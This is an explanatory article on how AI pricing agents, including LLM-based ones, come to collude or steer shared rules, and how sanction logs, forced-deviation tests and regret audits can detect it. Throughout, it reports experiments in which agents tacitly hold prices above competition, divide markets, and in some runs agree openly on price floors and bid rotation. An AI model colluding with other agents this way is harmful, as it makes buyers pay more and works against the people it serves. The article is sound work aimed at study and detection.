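# Collusion and steering through shared rules among AI systems, and how sanction logs, network analysis and compliance rates can reveal them

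## What are shared rules, sanctions, collusion and steering among AI systems?

Collusion among AI systems is cooperation that benefits the systems at someone else's expense, when they should be acting independently or serving a common task. The usual example is several sellers' pricing software keeping prices high. Steering is a related problem inside a group, in which one or a few systems shift how the group works toward an outcome that serves them or an outsider and that the group's task did not call for. Both work through rules that several systems follow and penalties for systems that break them.

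The AI systems discussed here are agents, meaning that they repeatedly choose actions on behalf of someone, such as a company that sells petrol or a team that needs a meeting room. Most recent experiments use agents built on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then plan, write messages and operate other software. Groups of advanced agents are still fairly rare, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), but some already trade assets worth millions of dollars.

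### Rules and sanctions

A shared rule, also called a norm or convention, is a regularity that several agents follow and expect each other to follow, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Suppose each team in an office has an agent that books meeting rooms, and the agents come to treat a booking as lapsed if nobody turns up within ten minutes. No manager issued this rule, and it does no harm, since it leaves fewer rooms empty. Now suppose the pricing agents of three petrol stations on one road come to treat 1.80 euros a litre as the minimum price. Nobody issued that rule either, but it makes drivers pay more for petrol.

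Something like the petrol case may already have happened. German stations began to adopt pricing algorithms (not LLMs) widely in 2017, and margins rose where few stations competed. Hammond and colleagues report a 28% rise in markets with two stations, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports roughly 36% in markets with two or three. But higher margins alone do not establish that the stations were following a rule.

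The definition includes the word "expect" because a pattern of behaviour is not enough to make a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does, but not because others do. People follow a norm on the condition that they believe others will follow it too and think it ought to be followed. For software, it is enough that an agent's choice depends on a prediction of how the others will act. If three stations charge 1.80 because of their own costs, the shared price is only a regularity. It reflects a rule if one of them would cut to 1.75 but for the response it predicts from the other two.

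A sanction is a penalty that an agent or an overseer imposes in response to conduct. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) uses the word only for penalties imposed after someone has detected and established collusion. We need the wider sense here because colluders also punish each other. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, mentions a case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with one targeted firm's ships. In the office, the other agents might refuse to swap rooms with an agent that holds on to empty ones.

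### A market with two sellers

A market with two sellers of the same good can make these ideas exact. In each round, each seller decides how much to produce without knowing the other's choice. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. This is a Cournot game, named after the economist Antoine Cournot. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists two decades of studies that used such games to test whether automated sellers restrain competition.

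Write q₁ and q₂ for the two outputs. The margin on each unit is 100 − q₁ − q₂ − 40, so the first seller earns

(60 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

For a given q₂, the first seller's profit is largest at q₁ = (60 − q₂)/2, which is its best reply. The second seller's best reply has the same form. The two outputs are best replies to each other only when both are 20, since (60 − 20)/2 = 20. Total output is then 40, the price is 60, and each seller earns 20 × 20 = 400. Economists call this pair of outputs a Nash equilibrium because neither seller can earn more by changing only its own output. It serves as the competitive benchmark. The benchmark price is above the unit cost of 40 because two sellers have some power over the price even when they compete. Any price above 60 is supracompetitive in this market.

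The sellers could earn more by coordinating. Their joint profit at a total output of Q is (60 − Q) × Q, which is largest at Q = 30. If each makes half of that, 15, the price rises to 70 and each earns 30 × 15 = 450.

The problem for the sellers is that when one stays at 15, the other's best reply is (60 − 15)/2 = 22.5. Switching to 22.5 lowers the price only to 62.5 and earns the seller that switches 22.5 × 22.5 = 506.25, while the other earns 337.50.

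| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
| Both restrain output | 15 and 15 | 70 | 450 and 450 |
| One cheats for a round | 22.5 and 15 | 62.5 | 506.25 and 337.50 |

A verbal agreement would not remove the temptation, because 22.5 would still be the most profitable reply to 15. If each seller keeps giving its best reply to the other's last move, restraint soon ends, and the replies go from 22.5 to 18.75, then about 20.6, then about 19.7, approaching 20.

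Buyers, the third party, gain the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. With this demand, their gain is half the square of total output, which is 800 under competition and 450 under restraint. Restraint therefore costs buyers 350 a round and brings the two sellers 100 between them. The remaining 250 is the lost value of trades that no longer take place.

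### Why restraint needs a threat

Restraint therefore fails in a single round. But if the rounds go on without a known end and each seller can see what the other produced, a seller can make its future output depend on the other's past conduct. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a textbook chapter on implicit cartels, calls the simplest such plan a trigger strategy. Each seller makes 15 as long as everyone has made 15. After any deviation, each makes 20 forever, and this permanent return to competition is the sanction.

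Whether the threat works depends on how much the sellers care about later rounds. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight on next round's profit, so that 1 euro next round counts as δ euros now, 1 euro in two rounds as δ², and so on. A seller that keeps to 15 earns 450 in every round, which is worth 450/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that cheats earns 506.25 once and 400 in every later round, worth 506.25 + 400δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule pays at least as well when

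450 ≥ 506.25 × (1 − δ) + 400 × δ,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (506.25 − 450)/(506.25 − 400) = 56.25/106.25 ≈ 0.53.

The numerator is the extra profit a cheat earns in the round it cheats, and the denominator is the drop from the cheat's profit to the profit under punishment. Restraint holds if δ, the weight on next round's profit, is at least as large as this ratio. Equivalently, the cheat gains 56.25 now and loses 50 in each later round. Those later losses are worth 450 today at δ = 0.9, which makes cheating unprofitable, but only 50 at δ = 0.5, which makes it profitable.

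The exact threshold is 9/17. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Networks Problem Set #9* gets the same fraction for a two-seller game with different units, because the choice of 100 and 40 only scales all the profits by the same factor. Restraint is harder with more sellers. If this market had three, each would produce 10 and earn 300. A seller that cheated would earn 400, and each would earn 225 under competition, so the threshold would be 100/175, or about 0.57.

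A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare ties δ to the delay between cheating and the start of punishment. If δ reflects only interest, a threshold of 9/17 corresponds to an interest rate of about 89% per round, so sellers that revise their output every week or every hour would have a δ well above the threshold. Instructions can also determine how patient LLM agents are. In the experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents with a high specified discount factor priced above the competitive level, while short-sighted agents did not.

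A threat must also be credible. Ivaldi and colleagues state two conditions: the punishment has to cost the cheat enough, and the others must find it in their own interest to carry it out. A permanent return to 20 meets the second condition because 20 is the best reply to 20. But it is a rather mild punishment, and harsher ones can be shorter. Suppose that after any deviation both sellers make 25 for one round and then go back to 15. In the punishment round, the price falls to 50 and each seller's profit to 250. If either seller fails to make 25, the round is repeated. This is a version of the "carrot and stick" strategy in the same textbook chapter, and in this market it lowers the threshold from 0.53 to about 0.28. A cheat gains 56.25 in one round, then earns 200 less in the next than it would have by complying. A seller that doesn't carry out the punishment also gains 56.25 (its best reply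 to 25 is 17.5, which earns 306.25), but it delays the return to a profit of 450 by a round. Sellers too impatient for the permanent threat to work can therefore still hold the price at 70 if the rule covers how to punish as well as how much to produce.

None of these calculations includes a message between the sellers. Each seller only has to see what the other did and respond. Economists call this tacit collusion because it involves no agreement in words, whereas explicit collusion does. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated vending business, run by the company Andon Labs in early 2026, in which an LLM agent proposed common price levels to its rivals. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction between tacit and explicit collusion will stay clear for agents that communicate differently from humans. Where permitted cooperation ends and collusion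 begins is a separate and partly legal question.

When the condition on δ holds, restraint can last, but it may not occur. Two patient sellers that make 20 in every round are also in equilibrium, as are pairs that settle on 16 or 18 each. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that economic theory is of little help in predicting which of these outcomes a given market will reach.

### Collusion and steering can occur apart

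Because many rules can last, some of them can favour one member. The even split at 15 each is collusion without steering, since both sellers gain 50 over competition and neither has shifted the rule in its own favour, while buyers pay a higher price. If the rule then shifts to 16 for seller A and 14 for seller B, the price is still 70 and buyers are as badly off as before, but A earns 480 and B earns 420. B may well go along, because it would earn only 400 under competition. A has steered the rule, perhaps by answering any output from B above 14 with a price war.

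Bending the rule in A's favor makes it less stable. When A makes 16, B's most profitable way to cheat is to make 22 and earn 484, so B keeps to the lopsided rule only if its δ is at least (484 − 420)/(484 − 400), or about 0.76. For A the figure is about 0.38. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same pattern when sellers compete on price, because the seller with the smallest share has the most to gain from cheating and the least to lose from retaliation. A can't push the rule as far as 17 and 13, because B would then earn 390, less than under competition, and the threat of a return to competition would no longer deter it from cheating.

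Steering can also happen without collusion. In the office example, unused bookings lapse after ten minutes. Suppose one agent starts to report other teams' rooms as empty after five minutes, takes the rooms, and refuses to swap with any agent that objects. If the others begin to release their rooms after five minutes, the rule has changed to benefit one team. The agent brought about this change alone, through the way it enforced a harmless rule.

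### The same machinery supports useful cooperation

Groups need sanctions for good purposes too, so sanctions among agents are not in themselves a warning sign. When each member's self-interested choice leaves everyone worse off, a norm backed by sanctions can restore the better outcome, an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through several theories of social norms. People punish those who do not cooperate even in encounters that will never be repeated, and *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) suggests that this habit may explain the high levels of cooperation in human societies. LLM agents have sometimes lacked the restraint that cooperation requires. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which 15 models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced models kept the resource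 from collapse in only 54% of cases.

The market model above also describes two boats that fish the same lake and sell their catch at a fixed price in a large market elsewhere. The more they catch together, the more fuel they need to find each tonne, so a tonne is worth 60 minus the total catch. All the profits in the table carry over, as do the temptation to take 22.5 and the threshold of 0.53. An agent that punishes the other for overfishing does exactly what the colluding seller does. Boyd and Richerson (1992) make this point in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. The lake and the market differ in how the rule affects people outside it. The two boats together gain 100 a round and no buyer pays more for fish, whereas the two sellers gain the same 100 and their customers lose 350.

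## How do competing AI systems reach a shared rule that nobody wrote?

In the two-seller market above, any output between 15 and 20 per seller could become the rule if the sellers are patient enough, but they still have to settle on one. AI agents can do this by learning from each other's moves, by reasoning alike because they run on similar models, or by talking. These routes often combine.

An LLM keeps no memory from one request to the next, so the developer of a pricing agent has to supply one. In each round, a program gives the model the seller's goal and cost, a list of recent prices, sales and profits, and the notes the agent wrote in the previous round. The model writes out some reasoning, revises the notes and sets a price. The market then determines how much each seller sells, and the program adds the results to the list for the next round. If an agent tries a lower price and its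 rival follows, the agent can use that lesson only while it remains in the list or the notes.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, describe a run in which a rule forms within a few rounds. They paired an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a fixed program. All buyers went to the cheaper seller, or split evenly when the prices were equal. The program raised its price by one step after any sale and lowered it by one step after a round without sales. From the third round on, the agent charged the same price as the program, which it had to predict because both sellers set their prices at the same time. Each tie gave the program a sale, so it raised its price another step, and the agent matched the increase. By round 21 both were charging the most that buyers would pay. Nobody had told the agent to match the program's price,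 and for most of the climb it could have won every buyer by charging one step less.

### Learning from rivals' moves

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, set up a market that several later experiments copy. They took it from Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who had used it in 2020 to show that a simpler kind of learning algorithm can come to price above the competitive level. Two sellers offer similar goods that cost 1 to make, and each sets a price. Of 100 potential customers, seller 1 wins

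q₁ = 100 × A₁/(A₁ + A₂ + 1), with A₁ = e^(4 × (2 − p₁)),

where p₁ is its price, A₂ has the same form for the other seller, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The goods differ a little, so a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. The competitive price is 1.47, at which each seller has about 47 customers and earns 22.3. Joint profit is largest at 1.92, the monopoly price, where each has about 37 customers and earns 33.75. A seller that dropped from there to 1.66 would earn about 41 for one round, so the temptation to cheat is the same as before.

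Both agents ran on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Each agent received both prices and its own sales and profit for each of the last 100 rounds. Neither agent was given the demand formula or told that its rival was software, and their instructions contained nothing about retaliation.

The researchers compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", while the undercutting prompt added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each prompt 21 times for 300 rounds, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, nearly halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With the profit prompt, prices were considerably higher, in some runs above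 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. A gap in knowledge does not explain the difference, because agents with the profit prompt also confirmed, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

The agents' notes contained a possible reason. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mention a price war, but 221 of those are about avoiding one, and the profit prompt produced most of them. What a model writes may not affect what it does, so the researchers tested whether such sentences influence prices. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", and let the model choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered it by 0.038. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but it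 did so in both cases, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

Worries about price wars raise prices, but they probably explain only part of the increase. In the runs with the undercutting prompt, the inserted warning raised prices by 0.058, while the agents' ordinary prices ended 0.22 above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues describe these worries only as a contributing factor.

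The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. With the profit prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by the rival was associated with a price about 0.01 lower in the next round, and roughly half of that response carried over to the following round. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about 0.002. If agents faced no harsher punishment than this, undercutting would be profitable. But these averages come from ordinary price changes in the later rounds, and an agent might respond differently to a large cut that it has never seen.

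GPT-4 is now an old model, so in February 2026 the researchers repeated the runs with the profit prompt on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Profits reached a little under half of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Sellers earned less than they had with GPT-4, but buyers still paid clearly more than the competitive price. A 2025 follow-up study by the same group also found the tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

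A shared rule can also settle who sells what. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents sell the same two products. Each agent chose how much of each product to make, and the agents could not exchange messages. The price of a product was 100 minus half its total output. In the main version, seller 1 could make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and seller 2's costs were reversed.

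If the two sellers compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to produce and 27 of the other. Both prices are then 63.3, and each seller earns about 1,444. If each makes only its cheaper product, it makes 60 units, the price is 70, and each earns 1,800. A seller that re-entered its rival's market for one round could make 20 units there and earn an extra 200, while its rival would lose 600. By the same calculation as in the one-product market, the threat of a return to competition prevents this if δ is at least 200/(2,000 − 1,444), or about 0.36. So dividing the products is easier to sustain than splitting a single product evenly, which required a δ of at least 0.53.

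Lin and colleagues measured the division of the markets with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. It is about 0.54 in each market under competition and 1 when one seller has the whole market. They measured the harm to buyers by dividing the buyers' gain by what it would have been under competition. This ratio falls to 0.67 under a perfect division. In a run with GPT-4.1 that they present as representative, the index reached 1 for both products and the ratio was about 0.73. Agents that had left a market never returned, although returning would have been profitable in the short run.

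The index alone would be poor evidence of collusion, because each seller gives up the product it is worse at making, and some such specialisation is efficient. The loss to buyers is stronger evidence, as is a run with costs of 49 and 50, in which the agents divided the market even though specialising offered almost no efficiency gain. Of the six models tested (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), many divided the products, but only a few also held back output enough to hurt buyers. All six date from 2024 or 2025. A 2026 replication of the experiment added fines.

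### Similar models, similar choices

Two sellers that cannot communicate must each predict what price the other will treat as reasonable. This should be easier for two copies of one model, because the price one copy favors is a good predictor of the price the other favors, even if neither has identified the other as a copy.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes AI agents making the same choices more often than most groups of people would. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

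The same post describes pricing games in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. The agents had no direct channel between them, but they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't establish it. Sellers with equal costs would also end up at equal prices if they competed hard, though lower than if they colluded, and the post does not give the price at which the agents matched. It also does not name the model.

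Similarity among agents can also undo cooperation. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does. The agents could talk to each other, and all adopted the same strategy. They then betrayed each other in the same round, and everyone's earnings collapsed.

Agents that are less alike can also keep prices high. Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the profit prompt with one that had the undercutting prompt. Both still priced above the competitive level, though the agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against another agent with the same prompt, and its rival earned more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* used the same market with two sizes of a DeepSeek-R1 model. When both sellers had the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, they settled at 1.80 after 195 rounds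 on average. When one had a version with 14 billion parameters, they settled at 1.78 but took 458 rounds. Models that differ therefore seem to need longer to find a rule, but can keep it once they have it. This is a mild test because the two sizes are closely related. None of these experiments with prices alone put models from different developers into one market, so it is still unclear how much of the high price depends on the agents being alike.

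### Open talk

Agents reach a shared rule much faster when they can talk to each other. When Anthropic gave the agents in its pricing game a private channel, one agent told the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers a wider range of models. Three sellers and three buyers took part in an eight-round auction. Each seller named the least it would accept and each buyer the most it would pay, and a matched pair traded at the midpoint. The agents could send each other messages. Their instructions set the goal of maximising profit over the whole session and explained how messaging worked, without suggesting a use for it.

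Sellers on all 13 models used it to agree on price floors, and some took turns. "Let's rotate who gets the high bid," wrote a seller that ran on xAI's Grok 4. Rotation would be hard to arrange through prices alone, because a seller has to lose a sale now in return for a better one later. Some of the cartels also seem to have included models from different developers, since Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear under the same game number, each proposing what price each seller should ask.

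The post's main figure is the share of games in which a model scored at least 7 out of 10 for illegality. This share ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with OpenAI's o3 at 51% and Claude Opus 4 at 36%. These numbers warrant some caution, partly because o3, itself one of the 13 models, assigned the scores based on the logs and messages. The post also does not compare prices with those in auctions without messages, so it does not show how much the cartels raised them. The instructions described the agent as a mere execution algorithm and assigned risk checks to another system, which may have made agents less careful about the law.

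In a variant, the researchers blocked messages between sellers, and some sellers arranged prices with individual buyers instead. These deals break the rules of a sealed auction, but buyers and sellers agree on prices in most markets, so calling the deals collusion uses the term loosely.

The newest models in these auctions date from mid-2025. Andon Labs used a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its vending simulation. Fish and colleagues cite that simulation as a sign that their own results, obtained without communication between agents, may understate what happens when agents can write to each other.

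### What weakens the rule

Instructions have the largest effect of anything researchers have varied. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* includes a check with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, in five runs per condition. Two patient agents settled at a price of 2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, each seller then earns about 24, hardly more than the 22.3 under competition, so the agents harmed buyers a lot and gained almost nothing. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion, the price fell to 1.04, just above cost. But a firm has little reason to add such an instruction, and an outsider may not be able to verify that it did.

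Impatience lowers prices if the instructions spell it out. Two DeepSeek agents with a discount factor of 0 charged the competitive price of 1.47. When one such agent faced a patient one, with a discount factor of 0.95, the average price was 1.62. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern at higher prices. Its mixed pair charged 2.00, less than two patient agents did but still more than a monopolist would.

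Fish and colleagues tried a vaguer instruction, which had no visible effect on prices. They changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price went from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often, perhaps because any reference to the future, even one that plays it down, makes the model write more about it.

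More sellers should make restraint harder, and the fragility experiments report that five DeepSeek agents priced only 3% above the competitive level. That figure is too low. It measures every market against 1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the formula has more terms in the denominator and the competitive price falls. Working it out for each number of sellers gives a different picture:

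| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. Five sellers did not settle on a common price within 1,000 rounds, but they still charged about 15% more than the competitive price. That estimate is conservative because it uses the average of the lowest price in the last round, which was 1.51. Having more sellers therefore weakens the rule, but less than the paper suggests.

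Bichler and colleagues found no steady decline in single runs. In a market where the cheapest seller gets all the buyers, cost was 0.10 and buyers would pay at most 0.36. Three Gemini agents kept undercutting each other and then restoring a high price, and their prices averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds. Four agents reached 0.36 in round 74 and stayed there.

Mixing different kinds of software also gives uneven results. In the fragility experiments, a DeepSeek agent played against a Q-learning program of the kind Calvano and colleagues had studied, which keeps a table of how profitable each price has been after each pair of last-round prices. The two never settled on a common price. The lower of their final prices averaged 1.51 when the table was fixed and 1.58 when the program went on learning. The agent tried to hold its price steady so that the program would cooperate, but the program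 kept changing its own. Yet in the run described at the start of this section, the fixed program and its LLM rival rose to the price ceiling together. The outcome seems to depend on whether the other side responds predictably and rewards a higher price. Against another learning algorithm, which used the agent's visible price to calculate what every alternative would have earned, the high price broke down after about 200 rounds. That algorithm had stayed one or two steps below the agent throughout and taken 71% of the profits.

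### What the agents can see

A threat deters only if someone notices the offence. Let ρ be the chance that the other seller detects a cheat. In the market with outputs of 15 each, a cheat gains 56.25 at once and loses 50 in each later round, but now only if the rival notices. Restraint then requires

δ ≥ 56.25/(56.25 + 50 × ρ).

This is 0.53 if the rival always notices, 0.69 if it notices half the time, and 0.92 if it notices one time in ten. The fragility experiments tested the idea by hiding the rival's past prices from one of two patient DeepSeek agents. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices kept its own at about 1.60, and the other tried a few times to lead it upwards, then settled just below 1.60. With GPT-5-mini the price fell by the same amount, from 2.31 to 2.09, but stayed above the monopoly price.

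In the same market with Gemini 3 Flash, Bichler and colleagues changed what both sellers saw. Agents that saw the full list of past prices and set a price each round ended near the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price, and so did replacing the list with a summary. When the researchers made both changes and let agents choose only a mix of prices, once every 50 rounds, 13% of the gap remained. Requiring a mix of prices did not have this effect while the full list stayed visible. Each setup was run five times and the results varied a lot, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

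The agents' notes changed along with their prices. With full lists and visible rivals, at least 96% of the notes contained language about the opponent, such as avoiding price wars or returning to a high price after a low phase. With summaries and hidden rivals, at most 6% did, and the agents wrote instead about which of their own prices had sold well. These agents had little basis for expecting anything of their rivals, and a shared rule in the sense used here requires such expectations.

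This is the best evidence that the rules come from watching rivals, and it covers fairly recent models. Bichler and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Terra, in single runs with visible prices. With reasoning switched on, two of these agents averaged 0.29 in the winner-takes-all market, far above the competitive range of 0.10 to 0.126.

Hiding prices does not reliably prevent collusion, however. In one run, only one of two Gemini agents could see its rival's price, and it spent long stretches pricing near the ceiling of 0.36. The other learned from its own sales that goods still sold at high prices, and it raised its price too. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, and the agent that could not see its rival's price took 71% of the profits.

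## When does a shared rule amount to collusion?

The Gemini agent that could not see its rival's price still ended up charging a high price, but it is doubtful that the two agents colluded. Most economists use "collusion" only for high prices that sellers maintain by punishing anyone who undercuts them, whereas courts mainly look for an agreement, so the same market can meet one standard and fail the other.

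### High prices from poor learning

High prices alone do not prove collusion, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The paper cites a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning programs held back output. Some of those programs had no memory of past rounds and optimized only for the current one, so they could not punish a rival or be deterred by punishment. These programs held back even more than the others, probably because they had failed to learn how much they could earn by producing more.

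A pricing program can end up at the monopoly price because it ignores its competitor's prices. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, if only one seller raises its price from the competitive 1.47 to 1.57, it drops from about 47 customers to 37, and its profit falls from 22.3 to 21.4. But if both sellers happen to test 1.57 in the same round, each keeps about 46 customers and earns 26.3. A program that attributes this gain to its own price will conclude that higher prices raise profit. If the tests keep coinciding, it will end up at 1.92, the monopoly price.

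Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Misspecified Explore-then-Exploit Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show that sellers with a wrong model of demand can reach monopoly prices if they explore symmetrically. Their simulations of a real market for rented flats also produced prices above the competitive level. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that programs operating batteries quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They attribute this to imperfect exploration, meaning the programs try too few alternatives to discover what pays better, and show that a regulator may be able to correct it by intervening while the programs learn.

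Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that optimise this badly, so they consider such prices a lesser concern for competition authorities. But firms may not drop them, because a firm sees a profit above what competition would have given it and can't easily see the even larger profit that undercutting would have brought.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that sellers can also keep prices high while optimising well and making no threats. Quanta Magazine reported this result in October 2025 in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*.

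The result concerns programs that keep their regret low. Regret is how much more a seller would have earned with the best alternative, given what its rivals did. A no-regret program's average regret, measured against the best single price, shrinks towards zero as it learns. A no-swap-regret program meets a stricter standard, which is that it could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another, such as charging 1.60 wherever it had charged 1.70. If both sellers in a market use no-swap-regret programs, the average price becomes competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens if only one seller does.

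Suppose a good costs nothing to make, the buyer will pay up to 1 euro, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. Competition would push the price close to zero. Seller A uses a no-regret program. Seller B picks its price at random, with fixed odds that don't depend on what A does. B charges the full euro in 37% of rounds and between 0.37 and 1 euro in the others. The odds are set so that, across all rounds, B's price is above any given p in that range with probability 0.37/p. If A charges p, it makes the sale with that probability, so it earns 0.37 euros per round on average whatever p it picks in that range. If B makes the highest prices slightly more likely, A's program learns to charge just under 1 euro.

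A wins the 37% of rounds in which B charges 1 euro, earning about 0.37 euros per round on average. B wins the other rounds at lower prices and also averages about 0.37 euros per round. Buyers pay 0.74 euros on average, the same share of the monopoly price as in the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. If B undercut A in every round, A's program would learn to lower its price, and A and B would both earn less.

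B cannot be threatening A, because its prices do not depend on A's. B's odds don't have to be exactly right, since any plan that earns B at least as much as pricing at random would also leads to high prices. And if A's program has no swap regret, there are fixed odds for B at which neither seller would gain by switching to any other program. So an economist who defines collusion by punishment has to say that these sellers are not colluding, although buyers pay nearly three quarters of the monopoly price.

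### Forcing a seller to cheat

Researchers can test whether punishment keeps a price high by provoking it. Calvano and colleagues did this with pairs of Q-learning programs, each choosing among 15 prices and remembering only the two prices from the last round. In the 1,000 runs they examined most closely, profits ended 85% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The researchers then forced one program to charge the price that would earn it the most in a single round. The other program kept following its learned strategy, and the overridden program returned to its own in the next round.

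In runs that had settled at 1.78, the most profitable cut for one round was to about 1.60. The rival then cut its own price by 13%, to about 1.54. In most cases the low prices lasted five to seven rounds, and the cheat's total profit, with later rounds discounted, was 3% to 4% lower than if it had never cheated. Across all the runs, cheating was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

The drop to 1.54 doesn't look like much of a punishment, because a perfectly competitive seller would have reacted in nearly the same way. By the demand formula, a seller facing a rival at 1.60 earns the most in that round by charging about 1.53. Smaller cuts are more informative because the competitive response differs more from what the rival did. When the researchers forced a cut only to 1.74, the competitive price would have been about 1.59, but the rival again went down to about 1.54. Calvano and colleagues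 point to this overshooting as a sign of punishment, since a system merely settling back after a disturbance would be unlikely to produce it. They also found that programs priced close to the competitive level if they had no memory or cared little about later rounds.

Later work has weakened this evidence. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price *rises* also set off price wars. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and confirmed that a price cut lasting one round is usually unprofitable. But when they forced one program up to the monopoly price, the rival's price fell from about 1.78 to 1.51, with a drop in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. A seller protecting a cartel has little reason to punish a partner for charging more.

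Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan against each program's fixed policy, allowing for any sequence of deviations. This plan would have raised profits by 17.5% on average (10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original study). So the programs' reactions deter a single price cut followed by a return to the old price, but not a well-planned series of cuts. In another test, each program faced an opponent that followed a trigger strategy, and 77% of the programs undercut it within four rounds, which ended the high prices for good. The researchers conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the deviations that would raise their profits.

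*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of fact. In it, Matteo Courthoud retrains one program while keeping its rival's policy fixed. If the retrained program learns to earn more, he takes this as a sign that the rival's policy was not competitive. The two readings are compatible. A rival that always charges the competitive price leaves nothing to exploit, so a program that others can exploit is probably not pricing competitively. But the test does not show whether the high price depended on a threat.

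To force a deviation, a tester needs working copies of the programs and the power to override one of them. Ordinary sales data are a poor substitute because they rarely contain a large, sudden price cut. The tester also needs to pair each program with the one it learned alongside. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had learned in separate runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. A regulator that tests a seller's program against a stand-in might therefore observe competition even if there was none in the real market. With LLM agents, the tester would also have to restore the notes and price lists that each agent had at the time, and repeat the test many times because the agents' answers vary.

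### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed an audit that requires neither the program nor an experiment. It uses the log of a single seller. The auditor considers every possible way of replacing the prices that the seller charged and calculates how much the best replacement would have added to profit, while the rivals' prices stay as they were. Let p be the price in a given round, c the seller's unit cost, and x(p) the quantity it would have sold at p in that round. If s(p) is the price that replaces p, the regret is the largest value, over all choices of s, of the average of

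(s(p) − c) × x(s(p)) − (p − c) × x(p).

If two sellers in the market above both charge 1.92, each has a regret of about 7 per round, which is how much more it could have earned by charging 1.66. At the competitive price of 1.47, the regret is zero. The calculation doesn't depend on why a seller kept its price high, so the seller fails the test whether it feared a price war or never considered cutting its price.

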